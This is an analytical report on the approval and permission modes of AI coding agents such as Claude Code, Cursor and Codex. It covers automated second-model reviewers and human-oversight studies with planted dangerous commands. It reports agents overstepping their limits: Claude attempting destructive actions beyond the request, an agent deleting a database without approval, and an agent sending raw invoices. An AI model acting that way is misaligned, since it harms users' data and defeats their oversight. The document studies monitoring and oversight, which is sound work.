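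Counting only allow rules can be misleading. That count would place the same template among the loosest files, although its sandbox limits commands more tightly than many files with a single rule for Python do. UpGuard doesn't report how many of its files turned the sandbox on.

None of these sources publishes figures on how many people followed its advice. They may also be more careful than the average blog post or video, so they can't represent everything developers read. Finding out what developers usually see would require a sample, such as the top 50 search results for ways to stop approval prompts, and a count of how many mention isolation and how many only explain how to turn the prompts off.

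### Does advice change anyone's settings?

No published study shows that a tutorial or template changes what people allow agents to do. People who look up how to turn off approval prompts already want fewer of them. If they then switch to bypass mode, the tutorial may only have saved them time reading the documentation. Comparing people who read such guides with people who don't would therefore exaggerate the guides' effect.

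Changes to a popular template would give researchers a better test. Suppose a template that includes a Python rule has the rule removed on a known date. GitHub records when a project added each file, so researchers could compare projects that started from the template before and after that date. They would also need projects that began in the same weeks without the template, because news of a security incident could make everyone more cautious at once. The table gives invented results for the share of new projects with a Python rule:

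| New projects | Before the change | After the change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started from the template | 40% | 15% | −25 points |
| Started without it | 14% | 16% | +2 points |

The estimated effect is a fall of 27 points, since the share would otherwise have been expected to rise by two. This difference-in-differences estimate assumes that the two kinds of project would have followed the same trend if the template hadn't changed. Researchers could check this by comparing them over the preceding months.

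They should look at the same projects again some weeks later. If 38% of the later group had added the Python rule themselves by then, most owners who got the rule from the template would have added it anyway, and the template only gave it to them sooner. If the share was still near 15%, those owners had the rule mainly because it was in the template.

Public files would make this difficult. Most local settings files never reach GitHub, and the 472 settings files in Galster and colleagues' dataset are far too few, since only some would come from any one template. Later changes are also hard to see, because Madatha found that 58% of agent configuration files had only one commit. For those files, researchers couldn't tell whether the owner was satisfied with the rule or had changed it only on their own computer.

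A vendor could run a cleaner test because it controls the suggestions in its own prompts. It could randomly assign users to see a suggested rule that allows either every Python command or only the script in question, then count how many in each group had a broad rule two months later. Detecting a fall from 14.5% to 10% with the usual 80% power and 5% significance level would take about 830 users per group. The product's telemetry would show whether people in the second group wrote the broad rule by hand. The experiment would only make suggestions narrower, so it wouldn't add to users' risk.

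A vendor could study the influence of colleagues in a similar way. When developers accept a shared file that contains a Python rule, the vendor could check whether they later add the same rule to their own projects, and compare them with developers who joined teams without such a rule. A difference could still arise because cautious people join cautious teams. The vendor could reduce that problem by looking at each developer's settings before they joined the team, and by focusing on people whose employer assigned them to the project.

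## What does "keeping the default" mean once automated review is the default?

Most published figures date from when Claude Code users who changed nothing had to approve commands by hand. During 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Cursor and GitHub all offered modes in which a second model does some or all of the approving, and Anthropic and Cursor made theirs the default. In those two products, a user who keeps the default now sees few approval prompts, and anyone who wants to approve every command has to override the default.

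### How Claude Code's default changed

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced auto mode as a research preview. In March, it was available only on Team plans and only after an administrator had approved it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026). In early June, customers who used Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platforms still had to opt in by setting an environment variable, according to that week's release notes (Anthropic, 2026).

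Five months after the launch, the burden had shifted to those who didn't want it. From August 14, Anthropic applied these rules to new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans:

- Users who had never set a starting mode saw a notice, and their sessions began in auto mode.
- Users who had saved a different starting mode kept it, but might get a one-time offer to switch.
- Where a Team administrator had set a starting mode, nothing changed.
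- Enterprise customers, and those who used Claude Code through the API or a cloud platform, still had to opt in. Anthropic planned to switch them within about a month, after giving administrators time to review the change.

That last exception no longer applies. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode is the built-in starting mode on every plan and provider from version 2.1.283, for interactive sessions in a terminal or VS Code. Ganglani (2026), in *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules*, wrote in late November that almost nobody had noticed this extension. He may be right, since the terminal shows the notice only once, but he gives no count. His description of auto mode as a former paid-tier perk that now reaches everyone is misleading, because the Enterprise and API customers who got it last also pay.

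Some people who have never changed a setting still start in Manual mode. They include users of versions older than 2.1.228 (2.1.233 on Windows), users whose model doesn't support auto mode, and users in organizations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. A researcher would need to know each user's version, model and organization to tell which mode they start in by default.

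On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators would get an email before the change reached their organizations. The change probably affects many people who don't write code, and there are no earlier figures on how they used their approval settings.

### Cursor, Codex and Copilot

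Cursor changed its default before Anthropic did. On June 23, Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), a log of changes to Cursor's documentation, recorded a new page that listed Auto-review, the default, alongside Allowlist and Run Everything. The same update removed references to an older mode that combined an allowlist with the sandbox.

OpenAI introduced Auto-review in Codex in late April but doesn't seem to have made it the default. In May, *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* (2026) reported that Codex sent prompts to the user unless a setting named a different reviewer, and OpenAI's documentation describes the same setting. In August, *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) described a new command-line flag, `--approve-for-me`, that turns Auto-review on. Codex would have little need for the flag if Auto-review were the default. In OpenAI's September documentation,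 a person still answered Codex's prompts by default, and no later change appears to be public.

GitHub chose a narrower version. In Copilot's assisted mode, which became generally available on October 26, a model approves requests it classes as clearly safe, and the user decides on the rest. Users have to turn the mode on, according to Thomas in *GitHub Copilot généralise les autorisations assistées dans ses outils de développement*.

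### The same users under a new default

The switch to automated review as the default changed who counts as keeping the default, even if users did nothing. The table shows five invented Claude Code users on a Pro plan, none of whom changed anything between July and September.

| User | July | September | Who checks a new Python command, July → September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has never changed a setting | Keeper | Keeper | The user → a second model |
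| Has saved Manual as the starting mode | Keeper | Overrider | The user → the user |
| Has a rule for every Python command, but no saved mode | Overrider, if broad rules count | Unclear, because auto mode sets the rule aside | Nobody, because the rule allows it → a second model |
| Saved auto as the starting mode in June | Overrider | Keeper | A second model → a second model |
| Starts every session in bypass mode with a flag | Overrider | Overrider | Nobody → nobody |

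Label and supervision both stayed the same only for the user in bypass mode. The first user still counts as keeping the default but no longer approves anything. The second now counts as overriding it, even though they work the way that was the default for everyone in July.

An override rate that compares people's modes with the current default can therefore fall while people supervise less. Suppose 60 of 100 users start in Manual because they have never set a mode, 15 have chosen auto and 25 have chosen bypass. The override rate is 40%. When the default changes to auto, the 60 start in auto, so 75 users are on the default and the override rate drops to 25%. The share who approve commands by hand falls from 60% to zero.

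Whether the switch loosened supervision depends on how a user handled approvals before it. Ganglani tells teams that their "safety posture quietly loosened", which fits a team that read its prompts carefully. The user with the Python rule now has a check they did not have before, as does anyone who accepted Anthropic's offer to leave bypass mode. Anthropic's tests suggest that many people who click through their prompts are also better protected.

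### Sorting sessions by who checks

Researchers could avoid this problem by recording who decides whether an action goes ahead, whatever the default is at the time. Four groups would cover the main products:

- A person answers a prompt before the action runs.
- A second model approves or blocks the action.
- Only fixed rules or a sandbox limit the agent, so nobody judges the individual action. Codex belongs here when its prompts are off and its sandbox is on.
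- Nobody checks, and no technical limit applies, as in bypass mode on an ordinary computer.

The third group includes some very strict sessions. Claude Code's `dontAsk` mode runs reads and tools the user has approved in advance, and denies everything else. The user sees no prompts, so a count of sessions without prompts would group this mode with bypass mode.

Most sessions mix several kinds of check, so we could sort a session by what would happen if the agent tried a risky action that no narrow rule covers. In auto mode, that action would go to the second model. In Copilot's assisted mode, the user would have to decide, so the session belongs in the first group even if a model has cleared most other requests. A Manual mode session with a rule allowing all Python commands belongs in the third group, because that rule covers almost any action.

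A person may also review the agent's finished code when it is proposed for a project, but a model can now do this review too. ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* describes a beta service in which Claude can approve routine code changes if a team's policy allows it, while riskier changes go to a person. Anthropic recommends that most customers first run it in an observe-only mode. A user in auto mode has much more human supervision if their team reviews every change by hand than if it lets Claude approve changes, so a full record would also note who checks the finished code.

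### The published figures, sorted this way

Few of the published figures fit neatly into the four groups, and those that do describe the months before the August switch.

| Figure | A person | A second model | Only rules or a sandbox | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code sessions, February study | 80% for new users, under 60% for experienced ones | None (auto mode came out in March) | Part of the remaining 20% to 40% | The rest of that 20% to 40% |
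| Claude Code interactive sessions at the start, June | Not published | Not published | Not published | 25% |
| Cursor requests, February | Not published | Not published | About a third, in the sandbox | Not published |
| Codex actions inside OpenAI, with a person answering | 7.2% | None | 92.8% | None |
| The same Codex actions with Auto-review | 0.03% | 7.17% | 92.8% | None |

The first row is approximate because its "person" column contains every session with at least one manual approval, even if the user approved one command and a saved rule allowed fifty. The 25% in the second row includes bypass sessions inside containers, which belong in the third group.

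The Codex rows come from a snapshot of 10,000 actions that Trębacz and colleagues published when OpenAI introduced Auto-review. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have stopped the session in manual mode. With Auto-review, the second model approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. The drop from 720 stops to three is 240-fold, consistent with the paper's "roughly 200x". Trębacz and colleagues call the snapshot illustrative and warn that the ratios depend on the task and the sandbox.

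Switching to Auto-review affects few actions, because the sandbox handles about 93% of them either way. But in every session, it moves the decision on risky actions from the user to the automated reviewer. For supervision, that change matters more than the share of actions affected, because the 720 requests include the actions that could do damage outside the project.

Trębacz and colleagues say they measured OpenAI's 99.1% approval rate against "user-approved queries" from March 2026. If the sample contained only requests that people had already approved, the rate shows that the model nearly always agrees with those approvals, but not how often it approves requests that people had refused.

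The closest published number for Claude Code's auto mode comes from the software company Gusto, where the classifier denied at least one action in about 10% of sessions since mid-May. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the classifier does "real work" without getting in the way, but doesn't report how many denials were mistakes or how often the session then went back to a person.

### When the recorded mode isn't the user's choice

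Cursor's switch to Auto-review caused a dispute about consent because the approval card has a pre-ticked box that changes a user's mode if they approve a command without unticking it.

In the forum thread *Run mode not respected*, a user who had deliberately chosen Allowlist objected that one approval shouldn't override that choice. A Cursor staff member called the pre-ticked box "an intentional nudge" to introduce the new mode, Auto-review, but accepted that it wasn't clear enough on consent and promised to pass the feedback on. The staff member also defended the mode as safe, saying it automatically approves only low-risk commands and puts others through further checks.

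In a second thread, *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, a user reported that the setting had switched away from Allowlist at least ten times since June 30, and that the agent had deleted a database with a command he hadn't approved. Staff said the setting was saving correctly, but each approval with the box ticked had changed it again. Another employee said Cursor designed the box carefully because Auto-review is safer for most Allowlist users, who "simply click Run on every command". That may be true, but people who click without reading the command are also unlikely to read the box, so the nudge would work best on those who hadn't thought about their settings.

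One participant couldn't find the box, so it may not explain every case. Whatever the cause, the share of users who have ever used Auto-review would always include someone who switched back and forth ten times, while a count on a single day would depend on whether he had reset the mode that morning.

Claude Code's settings files can mislead researchers in a different way. As an earlier section explained, the program ignores a project file that sets auto or bypass as the starting mode. If the file sets bypass, a terminal session starts in Manual. If it sets auto, Anthropic's documentation says the session starts in the built-in default, even if the user has saved another mode in a personal file. That default is now auto, so a programmer who has saved Manual for every project would apparently still start in auto in any project whose file sets it. A researcher who relied on the settings files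 would wrongly record the first session as bypass and, from the personal file, the second as Manual.

Users can also change modes by answering a prompt. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, the first option in the documentation's list is to approve it and use auto mode, and the second is to approve it and review each edit by hand. A user who starts in plan mode out of caution can therefore be in auto mode a few minutes later, and a count of starting modes would miss the switch.

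Bugs add some noise to the data. According to Anthropic's *Changelog*, version 2.1.251 fixed a bug that made the first session after a new installation start in Manual instead of auto mode. A count of new users' first sessions before that fix would have included some users who only appeared to prefer manual approval.

OpenAI's users can be just as unsure about what is running. One user saw a large number of Auto-review turns in a usage report and asked on OpenAI's forum what triggered them and whether they could be turned off (*What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*). An administrator may have turned the mode on, or the user may have done so and forgotten.

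### When an employer makes the choice

When an employer sets the starting mode, one decision can look like hundreds of individual choices. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees, who would make up 11% of a sample of 5,000 users. Under Anthropic's HIPAA configuration, users instead start in Manual unless something else sets the mode.

Claude Code users can switch from the starting mode they are given, either at launch or during a session, so the employees at Garner Health may not all have stayed in auto mode. To rule out a mode, an administrator has to use a separate setting, such as `disableAutoMode`, which removes auto mode from the choices. Before version 2.1.251, `disableAutoMode` didn't affect sessions already running in auto mode.

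Administrators' control has grown in other ways. According to Anthropic's release log, settings that Team and Enterprise administrators send through Anthropic's servers have applied without an approval prompt since October 31. Thomas reports that a company using Copilot can set the default mode, forbid the mode that allows everything while keeping the assisted one, or turn the assisted mode off.

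No vendor appears to have published how many administrators set or forbid a mode. Anthropic names Adobe, Nuro, Gusto and Garner Health as companies whose teams run auto mode as their production default, but it chose them as success stories. A useful count would separate organizations that only set the starting mode from those that forbid a mode. It would also give the number of users in each group, because one large bank could have more users than hundreds of small firms.

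### What a count of returning users would show

Since August, no vendor seems to have published how many users went back to manual approval or stayed in bypass mode. Anthropic could calculate this from its telemetry, and the result would be the best available evidence of how much the default affects which setting users choose.

Suppose 1,000 subscribers had been starting in Manual without ever having saved a mode. Two months after the default switches to auto, 900 start in auto, 60 have gone back to Manual and 40 start in bypass mode. Before the switch, all 1,000 seemed content to approve commands by hand, but only 6% cared enough to restore Manual. Most of the others had been in Manual because the product put them there. If 400 had gone back, we would have to conclude that many of the 1,000 had wanted the prompts.

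The 900 wouldn't necessarily prefer auto mode, though. Some would have missed the notice, some wouldn't know how to change the setting, and some would have tried Manual again and found the prompts more annoying than before. Anyone who disliked the change enough to stop using Claude Code wouldn't appear in the count.

The one-time offer to users with a saved mode would give a clearer signal, since they have to answer yes or no. However, few people would have saved Manual while it was the default, so the offer went mainly to people who had saved something else, such as accept-edits or bypass mode. Their answers would show how many bypass users accept a second model as a reviewer, but very little about how many people want to approve commands themselves. The offer also wouldn't reach users who turn on bypass mode only with a flag, because they have no saved mode.

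A count of users who return to Manual would also need to separate lasting changes from temporary ones. Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions for high-stakes changes to production systems. Someone who switches to Manual for an afternoon to update a live database is following that advice and hasn't rejected the new default. Saving Manual as the starting mode is better evidence of a preference.

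The staggered rollout offers another way to estimate the default's effect. Pro, Max and Team users moved to auto mode by default on August 14, while Enterprise and API users stayed in Manual until later unless they or their administrators chose otherwise. Comparing how auto mode use changed in the two groups over those weeks would work if their use had been following similar trends before. But Anthropic stopped charging for the classifier's extra tokens on August 7, only for the plans that were about to switch, so part of any difference could come from the lower price. Data from the week between the two dates would help separate the two effects, because any rise in auto mode use on those plans before August 14 can't be due to the new default.

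## Do people who keep the approval prompts supervise the agent?

A user who keeps the approval prompts can stop a risky action before it happens, but may not read the prompt closely enough to notice the risk. Anthropic publishes how often users approve these prompts, and several experiments have planted bad requests among ordinary ones to see whether users notice. How often people interrupt a working agent also matters, because some users supervise by watching the agent instead of approving each action.

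### How often people say yes

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August, Anthropic put the figure at 97%, but it doesn't say whether it counted the same way both times. The prompts had also changed, because some users had moved to auto mode and others had saved more allow rules. Newer models may also have proposed fewer commands worth refusing.

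Neither figure proves that people approve without looking, because an approval rate depends mostly on what the agent asks for. Suppose one command in 200 is harmful. A reviewer who refuses only the harmful ones approves 99.5%, close to the 100% of someone who never looks. Real users approve 97%, so on that assumption they must refuse many commands for reasons other than danger, such as that the command wastes time. OpenAI's automated reviewer examined all 720 requests in the snapshot by Trębacz and colleagues and approved 713, or 99%.

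People could also approve routine commands quickly and review risky ones carefully. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. If they do what they say, they could approve 97% of requests overall and still review the risky ones carefully.

Anthropic contrasts the 3% with the 39% of Claude's plans that users reject. The 39% shows that people don't accept everything Claude presents, but it's a poor benchmark for commands, because a plan proposes how to do the work and there are many reasons to want a different one. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, and some described drafting plans with the agent over several rounds, a process in which rejecting the first version is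 normal.

Finding out whether people notice danger requires a different number, the share of known dangerous requests that they approve.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded the tester's answer, and the dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

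The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Auto mode, given the same commands, blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, and that testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. The remaining cells follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
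| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The table also shows that a human backup would have added little. Testers caught about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of the 116 it let through, so the commands it missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too. Both checks together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone.

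Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue probably explains some of the fall. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, people who click quickly may have been more likely to see it late, and part of the fall would come from differences between testers.

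Fatigue also can't be the main problem, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. Shorter sessions might recover the 12 points that people lose over time, but people would still approve the dangerous command most of the time.

### How far to trust the experiment

The testers were working in an environment set up for a study, where deleting everything would not have hurt them. A developer about to run the same command on a company's only copy of a database would presumably check it more carefully. People who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual, but the lack of real consequences seems likely to matter more, so 13.6% is probably too low for people working on their own projects.

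The method may also have made the classifier's job easier. Auto mode checks whether an action fits what the user asked for, and a command swapped into an unrelated task doesn't fit. Real mistakes are often subtler. In March, Anthropic tested auto mode on 52 real cases in which Claude, while working on the user's problem, had tried something dangerous that went beyond the request. The classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as something the user had consented to, for instance by treating "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a project's history. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

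Anthropic doesn't report how many different dangerous commands it used, and 1,053 trials with five commands would reveal much less about the classifier than 1,053 trials with 500. It also doesn't report how often the testers refused safe commands, which matters because a reviewer who refuses everything would score 100%. For auto mode, at least, Anthropic had found in March that the classifier blocked only 0.4% of its employees' ordinary actions.

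The company commissioned the study and published it a week before making auto mode the default, and the result favors its product. No outside group appears to have repeated the study. But the gap is 75 points, so to match auto mode, people working on their own projects would have to catch six or seven times as many dangerous commands as the testers did. A few very careful developers might do that, but most probably wouldn't.

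### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, using only accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded how severe any harm in each session was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode also had a lower rate at every other level of severity that Anthropic tested.

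Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the pipeline flags. For example, each mode could have 100,000 sessions, 100 of them containing serious harm, and the pipeline could catch all 100. If it also flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode than in manual mode, perhaps because blocked commands trigger flags, it might flag 1,600 manual sessions and 4,200 auto mode sessions in total. The shares would then be 6.3% and 2.4%, although the two modes would be equally harmful. Anthropic doesn't publish the counts that would rule this out.

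Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode wasn't yet the default. People who work on live systems, such as production databases, have good reason to keep manual approval, so manual sessions could contain more serious harm because the work is riskier. The comparison could also understate auto mode's advantage, because if auto mode sessions run longer and contain more actions, the advantage is larger per action than per session.

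A user counted under "manual approval" may never have seen the harmful command. If a user in Manual mode had a rule allowing every Python command, as is common, and the agent deleted the rows with a Python script, no prompt would have appeared. Anthropic doesn't say how it treated such sessions. Including them is reasonable for comparing the modes as people use them, but then the 6.3% wouldn't measure how well people read their prompts.

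### What independent studies found

In two academic studies with no vendor product to promote, people stopped a larger share of bad requests than Anthropic's testers did, but still far from all of them.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people who don't work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. The agent attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven were overreach, meaning that they went beyond the tasks. The agent might buy a $25 lounge pass, for example, or read private messages. Participants used one of three designs:

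| Design | Participants | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Time spent on permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| A model allows some actions and passes on the rest | 44 | 10 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| The user writes four rules in advance | 35 | 10.9 on average | 39.6% | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

People who reviewed every action let through 94% of the necessary ones and blocked about 60% of the overreach, so they were clearly paying attention. Some of the overreach they allowed was harmless. For example, 30 of the 34 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but few people would mind. Excluding that action, they blocked 68% of the overreach.

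The 53.9% doesn't measure an automated reviewer's accuracy, because Yan's model couldn't block anything. It allowed eight actions and passed ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. The user approved nearly half of those. Claude Code's auto mode would normally have blocked a suspicious action itself.

This design tests the idea that people would review better if they saw fewer prompts. Participants who saw ten prompts spent about 12 seconds on each, and those who saw 18 spent about eight. Yet the participants who saw fewer prompts blocked slightly less overreach. Eighteen prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, so the result can't show what happens on a day with hundreds.

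The people who wrote their own rules are the closest match to users who keep prompts on purpose. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent asked, they approved 67% of the overreach, compared with 40% among people who had to approve everything. Yan warns that these groups didn't see the same requests, since an action blocked by a "never" rule produced no prompt. But participants also approved 24 of 56 overreach actions that they had said before the task the agent should never take.

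Part of the problem may be that the prompt shows too little. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file named `report.csv`, into which it has copied the raw invoices. The recipient is right and the file name is unremarkable, so even a careful person who sees only that request can't tell that the file contains the invoices. Claude Code users have a similar problem when a prompt shows only `python cleanup.py`, because the command doesn't show what the script does.

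Hossain and colleagues showed 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, through one of four interfaces. With an ordinary prompt, people approved 55% of the unsafe requests. That fell to 43% when the prompt included the exact details of the action, and to 32.5% when it also included the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps. When the prompt presented the same information as a statement of the consequences, the rate was 24%, although the difference between 32.5% and 24% could be chance. Approval of safe requests fell less, from 92% to 86%.

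Better prompts take longer to answer. The median decision took 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt and 33 seconds with the one that stated the consequences. A developer who gets 100 prompts a day would spend about 55 minutes on them instead of 27.

The studies differ most in how often something was wrong:

| Study | Reviewers | Bad requests | Share of bad requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 13.6% |
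| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 volunteers | Half | 45% |
| Yan, approving every action | 34 people outside software | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

People have less reason to keep looking for problems after approving 40 harmless commands in a row than when they keep finding them. Real coding is much closer to Anthropic's setup in this respect, so the 45% or 60% shouldn't be taken as typical of developers. The studies also differ in their tasks, participants and definitions of a bad request, and none of them varied how common bad requests were while holding everything else constant. Hossain and colleagues recommend that experiment.

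### Watching instead of approving

People who turn off the prompts may still supervise. In its February study, Anthropic found that Claude Code users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also auto-approve more sessions, so Anthropic thinks they move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder wrote of the same data that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions are fair, because the rate nearly doubles but rises by only four points.

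Users who interrupt the agent more often can still intervene less overall. A new user in Manual mode can refuse an action at the prompt, so they have less need to interrupt. If each turn brings three prompts and the user refuses 3% of them, they refuse something in about 9% of turns. If they also interrupt 5% of turns, they step in during about 13% of turns, more than an experienced user who has no prompts and interrupts 9%. Anthropic would need to publish refusals and interruptions together to show whether experienced users step in more.

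There are several other possible reasons for the rise, and different data would support each:

| Why interruptions might rise | What the data would show |
|---|---|
| Users switch from approving to watching | The same person interrupts more after turning off prompts, on similar tasks |
| Experienced users set harder tasks, with more mistakes to correct | The rise disappears when tasks are equally difficult |
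| Experienced users' turns last longer | Interruptions per minute stay flat |
| People who use the agent heavily always interrupted more | Those who reach 750 sessions already interrupted about 9% of turns in their first 50 |

To measure attention more directly, a vendor could, with users' consent, occasionally have the agent announce a harmless but obviously wrong step, such as editing an unrelated file, and count how many people stop it. This would be the equivalent of Anthropic's planted command for people who work without prompts.

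Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 and found that most rarely watched an agent's progress closely. Those who did watch mostly glanced at it. The developers talked much more about reviewing the finished work, perhaps partly because they gave agents small tasks that ended quickly. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

Later surveys found more mixed results. Most of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they stepped in while an agent worked, but 40% said they let agents run with little active monitoring. Just over half checked the result at the end. Some respondents must do more than one of these at different times.

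Interruptions are also a poor defense against a single bad command. A person watching the screen can stop an agent that has spent five minutes rewriting the wrong file, but an agent can delete a folder in less than a second, before the person has read the command.

### What people give up by turning the prompts off

If users approve prompts mostly out of habit, overriding the prompts removes little protection. Anthropic's experiment supports this to a point. Manual approval stopped about one in seven dangerous commands, while auto mode stopped nearly nine in ten, so a user who switches from Manual mode to auto mode replaces a weak check with a stronger one. A user who switches to bypass mode loses the weak check and gets nothing in its place, unless a sandbox or container limits the damage.

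The 13.6% could also have two explanations. Every tester may have had about a 14% chance of noticing the danger, or 14% of testers may always notice it and the rest never do. Anthropic's data fit both because each person saw only one dangerous command. Showing each person two would help tell these explanations apart. About 2% would block both commands if everyone had the same chance, but nearly 14% would if the same people always noticed.

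If a minority of people are reliably careful, they have good reason to keep approving commands themselves, regardless of the average across all users. Anthropic acknowledged in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who manually approves every action carefully. But people can't easily tell whether they belong to that group. Yan's participants reported similar levels of control in all three designs, even though those who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach.

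Prompts do stop some harm. Anthropic built its set of 52 overeager actions partly from sessions in which an employee had denied the action. It doesn't report how many of the 52 came from denials, whether the classifier missed any of those, or how many of the 3% of prompts that users refuse were for dangerous actions. At that rate, a developer who sees 100 prompts a day refuses about three, but all three might be harmless commands that would have taken too long.

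Another reason to keep prompts is that they make a person responsible for what the agent does. A team can ask whoever approved a command about it, and knowing this may make that person more careful. But someone who approves a hundred commands a day without understanding them can't really answer for any of them. Some developers take responsibility for the finished work instead. One of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees read and approved every line of code because his coworkers would make decisions based on his knowledge of it. Others relied on test results, or on the agent's plan, without checking closely that the agent had followed it.

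Anthropic's February study describes oversight differently, as "being in a position to intervene when it matters", according to jc-aiwiki's summary, *Measuring agent autonomy*. By that standard, a user without prompts who notices problems and can fix them supervises better than one who routinely approves every prompt. The study also credits agents that ask for help, and the same summary reports that on complex tasks Claude Code stops to ask questions more than twice as often as people interrupt it.

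How well this works depends on whether people can undo the action. A developer who finds a bad edit an hour later can restore the old version with Git, but nobody can take back a password the agent has posted on a public website, so intervening in that kind of action is only useful beforehand. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should show whether the user can reverse an action, and that products should ask for extra confirmation when recovery would be difficult. Such prompts would be much rarer than today's. It is unclear whether people would read them more carefully, since Yan's participants did no better with ten prompts than with 18.
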